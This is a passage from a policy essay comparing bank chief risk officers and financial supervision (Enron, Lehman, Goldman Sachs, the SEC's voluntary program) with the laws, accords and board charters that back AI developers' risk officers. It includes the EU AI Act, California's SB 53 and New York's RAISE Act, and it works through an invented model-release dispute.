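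Enron roughly fits the strong form of the claim, since it had no supervisor and Buy's formal power to refuse was ineffective. Yet the weak form can explain it too, because Enron's board gave Buy little support beyond that power. It didn't protect his analysts from being transferred or stop dealmakers from influencing their bonuses, and it had few reasons of its own to worry. Senator Joseph Lieberman said 10 of the 15 most recent outside directors had conflicts of interest, such as consulting contracts and donations to favored charities. Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert, pointed out at the same U.S. Senate hearing that directors held many stock options, which gain when the share price rises and lose little when it falls.

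### A supervisor that firms could leave

Lehman is a closer comparison because it did much of what large banks do. Before 2004 no federal agency supervised big American investment banks as whole firms. The SEC regulated their brokerage subsidiaries, but Naked Capitalism's *Lehman* (2010) quotes the bankruptcy examiner's finding that Congress had given neither the SEC nor anyone else authority over the parent companies.

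The SEC filled the gap with the Consolidated Supervised Entities program, which Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined. They agreed to let the SEC examine the whole group, to report their capital and liquidity, and to maintain specified risk controls. The SEC couldn't order firms to join, so it had to offer them something in return. The members' European operations avoided oversight by the European Union, as SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* explains, and their brokerage subsidiaries got more lenient capital rules. Naked Capitalism considers these rules a bribe that let the firms borrow more, though how much extra borrowing they caused is disputed.

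It had no license to revoke either. A firm that disliked a demand could leave, so the SEC's power had a ceiling:

*most that a demand can cost the firm = what leaving would cost the firm*

Suppose, using invented figures, that leaving the SEC's voluntary supervision would cost Lehman $200 million a year in extra capital and European supervision. The SEC could then insist on better risk reports that cost $20 million, and perhaps on a cut in property investments that cost $150 million. If the cut cost $500 million, Lehman would do better to leave. A voluntary supervisor is therefore weakest in the disputes where a CRO most needs its help. A bank can't leave supervision in this way, because although it can sometimes change supervisors, it must have one to remain a bank.

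SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the program on September 26, 2008. By then it had no firms left to supervise. JPMorgan Chase had bought Bear Stearns, Bank of America had agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, Lehman was bankrupt, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Cox concluded in his *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work", and that the firms' freedom to withdraw had weakened the program's perceived mandate. The White House accord that AI developers signed in September 2026 is also voluntary.

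Cox's explanation was also convenient for the SEC, because it blamed the program's design. The agency's inspector general had just published a harsher account, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), which found that staff had noticed Bear Stearns' high borrowing and its concentration in mortgage securities but had not made it reduce either. Bear Stearns had met the program's capital requirements all along. American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* adds that the inspector general criticized the SEC's oversight of the firms' risk assessments.

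Mary Schapiro, who succeeded Cox, accepted part of the blame. According to Courthouse News, she told Congress in 2010 that the program was "undermanaged" and "never adequately staffed", and that the SEC could have pushed the limits of its authority further than it did. If she was right, the program failed partly because the SEC didn't use the power it had. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had much more power and were also slow to use it, so compulsory supervision doesn't solve this problem.

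### Lehman's movable limits

A federal bankruptcy court appointed the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why Lehman had failed. He reported that the firm "repeatedly exceeded its own internal risk limits and controls", according to CNNMoney (2010).

Lehman used sophisticated methods to measure risk. In testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2010), Valukas explained that every day the firm estimated how much it could expect to lose and still make a minimal profit, and compared its positions with a firm-wide limit. The weakness was the limit, which Lehman raised three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4.0 billion. If its positions had put $3 billion at risk throughout, they would have gone from 130% of the limit to 75%. A report to the board would have shown the problem disappearing even though Lehman had not sold anything.

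Executives had other ways around the controls. Lehman had limits on the size of single deals and on its total holdings of certain assets, but the Los Angeles Times' *Lehman's collapse was all its own fault* recounts that the firm exceeded them when they got in the way. Lehman also ran stress tests, which estimate losses in bad conditions, but left out its riskiest real estate and private equity investments, so a CRO could not use the results to argue against those investments.

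Madelyn Antoncic was the CRO for most of this period. Valukas testified that in 2006 and 2007 the risk function reported to the head of a business line, though an SEC rule required it to report directly to senior management. In 2007, as the mortgage market deteriorated, Lehman moved Antoncic to a government policy post and made its chief financial officer the new CRO. Nobody outside Lehman had to approve the change.

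The SEC's staff received Lehman's risk reports, knew the firm was over its limits, and let it continue. Lehman also failed three stress tests that the SEC and the Federal Reserve assessed jointly, Courthouse News reports. Valukas believed the SEC could have used the voluntary program to make Lehman act. Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, said the Fed wasn't Lehman's supervisor and had only the "nuclear option" of letting it fail. American bank supervisors had the same difficulty before 1966.

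Private law didn't help the CRO either. American courts apply the business judgment rule, which gives directors wide discretion over decisions they make in good faith, unless there is fraud, gross negligence or other misconduct. Valukas concluded that Lehman's decisions to take more risk, however poor, fell within that discretion. Shareholders can therefore rarely get a court to enforce a risk limit that a company sets for itself.

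Lehman is better evidence for the strong form than Enron, because it had professional risk staff, daily measurements and written limits, and these did not restrain the firm when property deals looked profitable. But the board let management raise the limits, and the CRO's reporting line was compromised from the start. As at Enron, the internal protections that the weak form relies on were mostly absent.

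### Goldman Sachs under the same program

Goldman Sachs had the same voluntary supervisor as Lehman, traded in the same markets and could also have left the program. In December 2006 its mortgage business lost money for about ten trading days in a row. The sums were small for Goldman, but the chief financial officer, David Viniar, called traders, risk managers and controllers into a meeting to review the positions. They decided to reduce the firm's exposure to mortgages. Over the following months Goldman sold holdings and bought protection, while Lehman was buying more property.

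Goldman's handling of bad news is a better explanation for the difference than SEC supervision or the personal wealth of the people in charge. The SEC supervised both firms, and Lehman's executives and staff also owned a large part of their firm. Goldman's controllers, who didn't work for the traders, insisted on valuing positions every day at prices the firm could get, so losses appeared early and were hard to dispute. The controllers and the risk managers reported to Viniar, who was senior enough to summon the head of any trading desk. Goldman also moved people between trading and control jobs, so a career in control didn't mark someone as second-rate.

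Goldman's case counts against the strong form of the claim but doesn't refute it, because management agreed with the warning. The mortgage business had also begun to lose money, so acting on the warning didn't mean giving up an obvious profit. A warning in 2005, when mortgages were still very profitable, would have been a harder test.

Goldman's risk managers were protecting Goldman from losses. In 2010 the firm paid $550 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors in a mortgage security it sold in 2007, while it was reducing its own exposure. A company can heed warnings about its own losses and be much less attentive to other people's. Most of the harm that an AI risk officer worries about would fall on people outside the company, so a developer with Goldman's habits might still ignore that officer.

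### Cases chosen because they failed

Investigators examined Enron and Lehman because they collapsed. Firms that are doing well don't have examiners appointed to read their risk committee minutes. Suppose that, of 1,000 firms without compulsory supervision, 400 ignore their risk officers and 600 listen to them. If 10% of the 400 and 2% of the 600 fail, 52 firms will fail in total.

| | Firms | Failures |
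|---|---|---|
| Ignore the risk officer | 400 | 40 |
| Listen to the risk officer | 600 | 12 |

Of these firms, 60% listen to their risk officers, but 77% of the ones that failed had ignored them. Someone who studied only the failures might therefore conclude, wrongly, that firms without a supervisor seldom listen. Adding Goldman doesn't solve the problem, because it became famous for avoiding the worst of the losses and so would be chosen for its success.

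The failures also can't show what a compulsory supervisor would have changed. Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, had one throughout, yet its CRO, Ronald Cathcart, seems to have been treated much like Lehman's. He later testified that management shut him out of important meetings, and the bank dismissed him in 2008, months before it failed.

A few detailed cases are more useful for testing whether a particular safeguard is enough on its own, because one counterexample can show that it isn't. A required signature wasn't enough at Enron, because the person signing had too little time and too narrow an idea of the job. Regular attendance at board committees wasn't enough either, since Buy attended and kept quiet about the Raptors. At Lehman, a numerical limit didn't restrain executives because they could get it raised.

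To find out how often risk officers win disputes without a supervisor, a researcher would have to choose firms before knowing how they turned out. Hedge funds and privately owned commodity traders are good candidates, because many have risk managers and few have a prudential supervisor. A sample of such firms from 2005, with a record of which trades the risk manager opposed and what happened, would be more useful than another inquiry into a bankruptcy. The firms have little reason to open their files, so the most likely sources are former risk managers and the large investors who question risk managers before investing.

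## Checking which laws and public commitments stand behind an AI developer's risk officer

Enron had no prudential supervisor at all. That is no longer quite true of AI developers, because EU officials can now fine them, three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and six companies have signed a safety accord with the president. An AI risk officer who wants to know what this is worth in an argument has to check what officials can actually do under each law. Four questions cover most of what makes bank supervision useful to a CRO:

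1. Who may look inside the company, and can they see a written objection?
2. Who outside management must approve the decision?
3. What does a breach cost, and is ignoring the risk officer a breach at all?
4. Can the company punish the officer for objecting or for talking to officials?

Before asking them, the officer should check that the law is in force and applies to the company.

An invented case makes the answers easier to compare. A developer in San Francisco will take in $50 billion in 2026 and plans to release a new model worldwide in mid-December. Outside evaluators have had the model for eight working days. They found that it helps more than earlier models with one dangerous biology task, but they did not have time to measure how much more. The AI risk officer wants another month of testing. The chief executive thinks the delay would cost $100 million in profit and releases the model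 on schedule.

### The European Union's act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but the invented developer's new model gets no such delay. The strictest rules cover models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, unless the AI Office, the part of the Commission in charge of these rules, grants a waiver. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", keep them secure and report serious incidents.

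A code of practice sets out how a developer can comply with the act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign the code. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, and can expect more requests for information. The act still binds a developer that rejects the code, unlike the SEC's voluntary program, which Lehman could have left.

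The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and their access may include source code. In the invented case, it could request the evaluators' notes and the risk officer's memo. But because it would have to ask for them, the risk officer can say only that the Commission might see an objection, whereas a large bank's CRO can count on examiners seeing one.

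Signatories of the code also send the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time of release, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. This may help the risk officer more than the power to demand documents, because somebody at the company has to tell a public authority in writing why eight days of testing was enough, which the chief executive may find harder than saying it in a meeting.

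The officer can also cite the code's recommendation that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release. Eight days is well short of that. The code also tells signatories to bring in independent external evaluators, unless the new model is similarly safe to an existing one or safer. The chief executive can correctly answer that 20 days is a recommendation and that the code leaves room for judgment, but the argument is then about why this model deserves less testing than usual.

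No EU authority has to approve the release. The Commission can afterward require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. This power resembles an order against a bank more than the approval a bank needs for a merger. A developer can also be fined for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, refusing access for an evaluation, or giving misleading answers to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take account of what the developer promised under the code.

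The code also contains something close to a CRO's job description. It divides responsibility for systemic risk among four roles:

- A board committee, or a similar body, oversees how the company manages the risks.
- The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive supports and monitors them, and can't also be in charge of research or product development. The code gives a chief risk officer as an example.
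- An internal auditor or someone in a similar position checks that the arrangements work.

This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. Several of the largest AI developers have signed a document that recommends most of this structure. Signatories also commit to giving their risk staff adequate resources, independence, and incentives to estimate risk correctly.

The code has no rule on who may dismiss the risk officer. Under the OCC's guidelines, a bank's board makes that decision, but an AI developer's chief executive could replace the officer without breaking any specific term of the code, as long as the dismissal wasn't retaliation. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblowing directive has made this protection a legal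 right, but only for employees whose contracts fall under EU law. The officer in San Francisco has only the company's promise, and any legal protection would have to come from California law.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its stricter requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

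State officials have no routine right to come in and read the developer's files, and nobody has to approve the release. Officials learn about a dispute only if it appears in a report, and the risk officer's objection in the invented case wouldn't appear in one because no incident has happened.

SB 53 helps a risk officer mainly by requiring a large developer to obey its own framework. Kodama and Chen explain that these commitments are legally binding, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The invented developer's chief executive has broken the law if the framework promises that outside evaluators will finish their tests before any release, but probably hasn't if it promises only "appropriate" testing. A framework could also require the board to hear the risk officer's objections, and skipping that step would be a violation too.

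A company that can be fined for breaking a precise promise has a reason to make vague ones. It can also change its framework, although it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The risk officer would at least see any weakening happen in public, which a bank's CRO often wouldn't.

California's protections for the risk officer are stronger than its inspection of the developer. A developer can't retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers, or colleagues with the authority to deal with it. If the officer sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the officer anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns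 anonymously, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

To be protected, the officer needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, which in SB 53 means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The officer in the invented case is in a position that a bank's CRO would recognize, knowing only that nobody has finished checking whether the model is dangerous. A court might say that isn't enough. But the law also protects reports that the company has violated SB 53, so a precise promise about testing would protect the public and also an officer who reports that the company broke it.

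### New York's new office

New York's law looks more like bank supervision. The state legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and rewrote it in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, two weeks too late to cover the invented developer's mid-December release. The law creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in the state. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that the office had just hired its first full-time employee. The office opened a registration portal on November 10, and a week later the state attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

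A bank can't operate without a charter, and a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the state code on these statements, requires only names, addresses, major owners and contacts. It requires no information about whether the company's models are safe, and it gives the office no grounds for turning down a developer whose safety is poor. A developer that operates without a statement must pay $1,000 a day. Developers also pay for the office, as American banks pay for the OCC.

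Most of the other requirements match California's, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for each violation after the first. With each new model, large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators took part. A company that describes eight days of interrupted testing as a thorough evaluation could be fined for making a misleading statement.

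No clause in the RAISE Act lets the office inspect a developer, approve a release or protect an employee. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts included third-party audits and whistleblower protections, but the final version dropped both. An AI risk officer in New York would have to rely on the state's general employment law for protection.

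The office can make rules, however, and could require developers to send it more information, such as their frameworks or what they learned after an incident. Asking how a company handled its risk officer's objections would be a modest further step. Legislators may go further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for state-licensed audits and more official scrutiny of how companies develop models. In September, Governor Kathy Hochul suggested that the state might follow California's lead and require an AI "kill switch" (Edwards, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, 2026). Illinois has its own law, SB 315, which starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

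### Whether Washington has overridden the states

A federal law could override all of this. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that New York's law conflicts with the Trump administration's wish for one national standard. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't override a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. The White House's national policy framework for AI (2026) was still only a proposal in July.

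New York was still registering developers and hiring enforcement staff in mid-November, so its officials evidently expected the law to take effect. A risk officer should still avoid internal safeguards that depend on a particular state law surviving. If the board also adopts a testing rule as company policy, the rule will continue to apply without the law.

### The White House accord

The federal government has asked developers for promises instead of passing a law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an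 external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

This structure resembles a bank's and includes the board committee that a CRO depends on, but it has no supervisor. The accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord may also have changed little, since the companies already followed several of the practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

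The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on December 3, the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
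- Also by January 31, each company will try to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review whether it is keeping to the accord.

The last commitment is worded more weakly than the rest. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim to have" the committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, so a company could hire one on December 31 and receive its first report in 2028 without missing a deadline. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing one.

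The accord's most promising feature for a risk officer is its auditors, who are outside the company and could confirm the officer's objection. But the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps to design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow review of them, and then writes a favorable report. Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but Enron's experience with Arthur Andersen suggests the example is realistic.

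After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's financial auditor and barred the auditor from selling the company many other services. If an AI company has signed the accord, its risk officer could ask the board to apply the same two rules to the safety auditor. This would cost little, and the directors would have trouble explaining a refusal.

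Two other federal efforts are also voluntary or unfinished. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of some frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The administration's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force plans a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and other problems. Its leaders warned that late reports and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but the task force didn't discuss any new rules at its first official meeting.

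That warning has some force because the federal government buys AI, controls exports and can create problems for a company it dislikes. A chief executive may therefore take the accord seriously even without a legal penalty. But political pressure depends on what officials want at the time, and a risk officer can't predict whether they would care about eight days of testing.

### Conditions on OpenAI

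OpenAI has additional obligations because a nonprofit controls it. State attorneys general oversee charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its plan to reorganize its business as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose along with profit. In October 2025, they agreed not to oppose it, subject to conditions.

Delaware's conditions for OpenAI are more relevant to a risk officer. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's safety and security committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but can attend all the company's board meetings and see its safety information. OpenAI must also give the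 attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes.

If the invented developer were OpenAI, its risk officer could take the eight days of testing to a committee with the power to stop the release. No American law gives a public official that power over an ordinary release. OpenAI's directors are supposed to ignore the $100 million when making a safety decision, whereas Lehman's directors could legally weigh safety against profit and choose profit.

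This is hard to enforce. A director who wants the revenue can say that releasing the model early serves the mission, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. The conditions set no fines, so an attorney general would have to go to court over a breach. The conditions also don't specifically protect the risk officer's job. Most members of the nonprofit's board can also be directors of the company, so the committee's independence depends heavily on its chair.

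### What Anthropic owes its investors

Anthropic took on different duties when it listed its shares in November 2026. Listed companies must tell investors about their main risks and can't mislead them. Their chief executives and chief financial officers must personally certify the regular reports, and the companies must have procedures for getting important information to those officers. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, have had these duties for years.

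Suppose the invented developer is publicly listed and has told investors that it tests every model thoroughly before release. The officer's memo would then be evidence that executives knew the statement was misleading. If the model later causes harm and the share price falls, shareholders can sue, and their lawyers will ask for the memo. If the developer's market value is $1 trillion, a 5% fall would cost shareholders $50 billion. Even a settlement for 1% of that loss would be $500 million, 500 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

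Securities law may therefore be the most expensive American law for a developer that ignores its risk officer, although Congress didn't write it with AI in mind. It penalizes companies for misleading investors rather than for endangering the public, so a company that announces "we sometimes release models before outside testing is complete" can keep doing so. The Supreme Court held in 2024, in a case involving the Macquarie group, that silence isn't fraud under the SEC's main antifraud rule unless it makes some other statement misleading. The company's lawyers might also advise everyone to put fewer objections in writing.

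The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, including to their own managers. An employee who wins a retaliation case can get the job back, which the OCC's procedure doesn't guarantee to a dismissed CRO. But the officer has to reasonably believe that the company is deceiving investors or breaking an SEC rule, and releasing a dangerous model doesn't by itself do either. An officer who wants this protection should say in the memo which public statement the release would contradict.

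### The stock-taking table

The last row gives a large national bank for comparison.

| Law or commitment | Who may look inside | Who must approve a release | Cost of a breach | Protection for the risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code, enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission, on request | Nobody, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Promises of independence and no retaliation; a legal right under EU contracts |
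| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Nobody routinely; the state gets reports | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation | Strong, for reports of catastrophic risk or violations |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody routinely; the state gets reports | Nobody, but the developer must register | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None |
| White House accord | An auditor the company chooses | Nobody | No fixed penalty | None |
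| Conditions on OpenAI | The nonprofit's safety committee | Nobody, but the committee can stop a release | No fixed penalty | None specific to the officer |
| Securities law, for listed developers | The SEC, when it investigates | Nobody | Investors' losses and SEC penalties | For reports of suspected fraud |
| National bank under the OCC's guidelines | Examiners, at any time | Agencies approve mergers but not ordinary business | Orders, fines and limits on growth | The board must approve dismissal |

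The third column is the same for every AI developer because none of them needs anyone's permission to release a model. Banks don't need permission for most of their business either, but they do need approval to merge, which gives supervisors a chance to raise old complaints. Regulators have few such chances with AI developers outside merger law.

### A $1 million fine and $50 billion of revenue

The penalties differ greatly. The earlier test for overrides compares the chance of a penalty times its cost with the gain from going ahead. The hypothetical developer gains $100 million by releasing the model a month early. If California were certain to detect a violation and impose the maximum fine, the expected cost would be $1 million, or 1% of the gain. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 11 minutes. Even a developer with $500 million, the law's threshold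 for a "large" developer, takes it in within 18 hours.

California would need to prove 100 violations for its fines to cancel the gain, and New York would need to prove 34. Filing reports on time costs a company almost nothing, so both states' fines are large enough to make it do that, but they are far too small to make it delay a profitable model.

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion, so a 7% chance of paying it would be enough to deter the early release. But the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for cutting short one round of tests. A $150 million fine would deter the release only if the chance of paying it were at least 67%. The Commission's enforcement powers are four months old, so a chief executive has very little experience from which to estimate that chance.

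All these figures also assume that the release broke a rule. None of the laws in the table prohibits overriding an AI risk officer. If the framework is vague, the published summary is honest and the company can defend eight days of testing, the chance of a penalty is close to zero, so the size of the fine doesn't matter. Bank examiners can criticize a decision as imprudent even if no specific rule forbids it, and much of the support a CRO gets from them comes from that discretion. No American official has the same discretion over an AI developer's decisions.

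### How much backing developers' risk officers have now

AI developers in the EU now have a supervisor, the European Commission. It can obtain internal information, test models, order changes and impose substantial fines. It also has discretion, because the term "systemic risk" is broad enough to cover many objections a risk officer might raise. It is weaker than a bank supervisor in that its staff don't routinely examine developers or review the dismissal of a risk officer. Still, an AI risk officer can truthfully warn a chief executive that a public authority might ask about a decision and act on the answer.

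The old description is still mostly right in the United States. Developers file reports with the states and make promises to the federal government. The main exceptions are California's protection against retaliation, which covers some disputes better than the bank whistleblower law does, and the power of OpenAI's safety committee to stop a release. Neither involves an official whose job includes reading the risk officer's objection.

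A risk officer in San Francisco can have the EU's backing as long as the company releases the same model everywhere on the same day, because twenty days of testing for Europe then delays the release for everyone. A chief executive who wants to avoid that delay can release the model in the United States first and in Europe a month later, when the tests are done. The officer would then have the Commission's support only for the European release. A company's release dates are therefore worth checking along with the laws. If its models regularly reach Europe late, its risk officer may be getting much less help from the EU than the table suggests.

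## Writing an AI risk officer's powers without a regulator

A developer's board can give its risk officer much of what the law doesn't, usually through a charter that sets out what the officer may see, decide and spend. No government agency enforces a charter, so each power in it needs some other means of making the chief executive respect it when ignoring it would be profitable. In mid-December, the chief executive of the hypothetical San Francisco developer wants the $100 million and so has a reason to refuse the risk officer another month of testing.

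### Who does the job now

Anthropic has the post most like a bank's CRO. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, committed it to maintaining a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff can report breaches anonymously. Under the 2025 version, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and informed the board before releasing it. On paper, either of them could block a release. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan was hard to ignore or dismiss because he was a co-founder, but as chief science officer he wasn't independent of the research he had to judge.

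OpenAI has had more trouble keeping such a post filled. Its first head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, moved to another job in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was advertising the post at about $550,000 a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that OpenAI filled it in February 2026. Later that year OpenAI split up the preparedness team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts the team as the third safety structure the company has dissolved.

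The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't give anyone on the staff a veto over releases. A Safety Advisory Group of senior employees recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees its decisions. The committee, chaired by computer science professor Zico Kolter, can block a release under the conditions that Delaware set in 2025.

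Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its February 2025 safety framework sent plans for handling dangerous capabilities to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, and named no individual who could stop a release. A committee may be harder to intimidate than one officer, but a member who objects can be outvoted without anyone outside the committee knowing.

### Information and the power to delay

The charter should give the officer standing access to test results, training records and release plans. A right to request documents is much weaker, because the officer has to know a document exists before requesting it. Engineers can make the access reliable by configuring the release system to withhold a model from customers until the officer's file is complete.

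Product teams can still get around this by calling a new model an update, or by letting thousands of employees use it for months before calling it a release. The charter should therefore define a release by who can use the model and how much its abilities have changed.

An officer may find a veto harder to use than a power to delay, even though the veto looks stronger. Vetoing a model puts billions of dollars of revenue at risk, and few boards would keep an officer who did that twice. Enron's risk officer could refuse to sign but signed anyway. A delay costs far less. If a month is worth $100 million to the invented developer, each of about 21 working days is worth nearly $5 million. The outside evaluators have had eight of the 20 days that the EU's code of practice recommends, so giving them the other 12 would cost about $57 million.

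A delay gives the officer little power if the release goes ahead automatically when it expires, because the chief executive can wait. If the model stays unreleased until directors act, the chief executive has to persuade them, but an officer could then hold up every model indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to tie each delay to an unfinished test that the officer names, and to end the delay when the test ends.

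### Overrides and independent directors

Somebody must be able to overrule the officer, because the officer will sometimes be wrong. If the chief executive can do so alone, the officer only gives advice, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does. The charter should reserve that power for non-executive directors and require them to sign a written statement of their reasons before the model is released.

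At a bank, written reasons matter partly because an examiner may read them. An AI developer has no such examiner, so its directors could write "we judged the risk acceptable" and file it. It would be harder to get by with so vague a reason if directors who overrule the risk officer had to forecast the results of any unfinished tests. Suppose novices complete a dangerous biology task 10% of the time with the earlier model's help, and the directors forecast no more than 15% with the new model's. If evaluators later measure 30%, the directors' own forecast will show that they underestimated the risk.

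The officer should also meet these directors on a fixed schedule without executives present, so that asking for a meeting doesn't look like an accusation. A company can easily compromise such a committee from the start. When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, so the chief executive helped oversee his own management's decisions. He left the committee that September. Independent directors can still depend on executives to explain the evidence. Appointing a specialist such as Christiano helps, and so would a small budget for hiring their own adviser.

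### Appointment, pay, dismissal and budget

A charter for an AI risk officer can copy the OCC's rule that directors approve a CRO's appointment, pay and dismissal. It should also require them to approve a transfer, a new reporting line or a breakup of the officer's team, because a company seldom has to fire anyone to weaken its risk function. Lehman moved its CRO to a policy post. Madry changed jobs, and OpenAI split up the preparedness team.

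Contractual severance pay won't stop a chief executive from firing the risk officer. Three years' salary at $550,000 a year is $1.65 million, less than 2% of what the invented developer gains by releasing a month early. Severance does make it easier for the officer to risk the job, but shares in the company make it harder. An officer who holds $10 million of shares and expects a delay to reduce their price by 3% has a $300,000 incentive to stay quiet. The company could instead pay the officer in cash, or in shares that the officer can't sell until several years after leaving.

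The budget has to include computing power as well as money, because a team can't test a large model without it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. It is hard for outsiders to check whether a team gets its promised percentage, and a product launch can delay the team's tests even if it has its full allocation on paper. The charter should give safety tests priority on a fixed set of machines in the weeks before a release, when other teams also need them.

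### Internal audit

Internal auditors can check whether these powers work in practice without deciding whether a model is dangerous. They could take the last 12 releases and record when the officer received the test results, whether anyone released a model during a delay, and whether the directors signed their reasons beforehand. If the officer got the results at least five days early for only four of the 12, even directors who know no biology can see the problem.

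Jonas Schuett argued in 2023 that frontier AI developers need an internal audit function. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have one, although Nasdaq doesn't. Most internal auditors know accounting better than machine learning, and a chief executive can keep them busy with financial controls, so the safety committee should choose some of what they audit each year. Even good auditors usually review a release after it happens, so they can protect the officer's later objections better than an objection to that release.

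### Outside evaluators under contract

A bank's chief risk officer can expect examiners to read an objection even if the officer doesn't send it to them. An AI developer can reproduce part of this with a contract that lets outside evaluators work in its offices and lets its risk officer send them any objection without asking permission.

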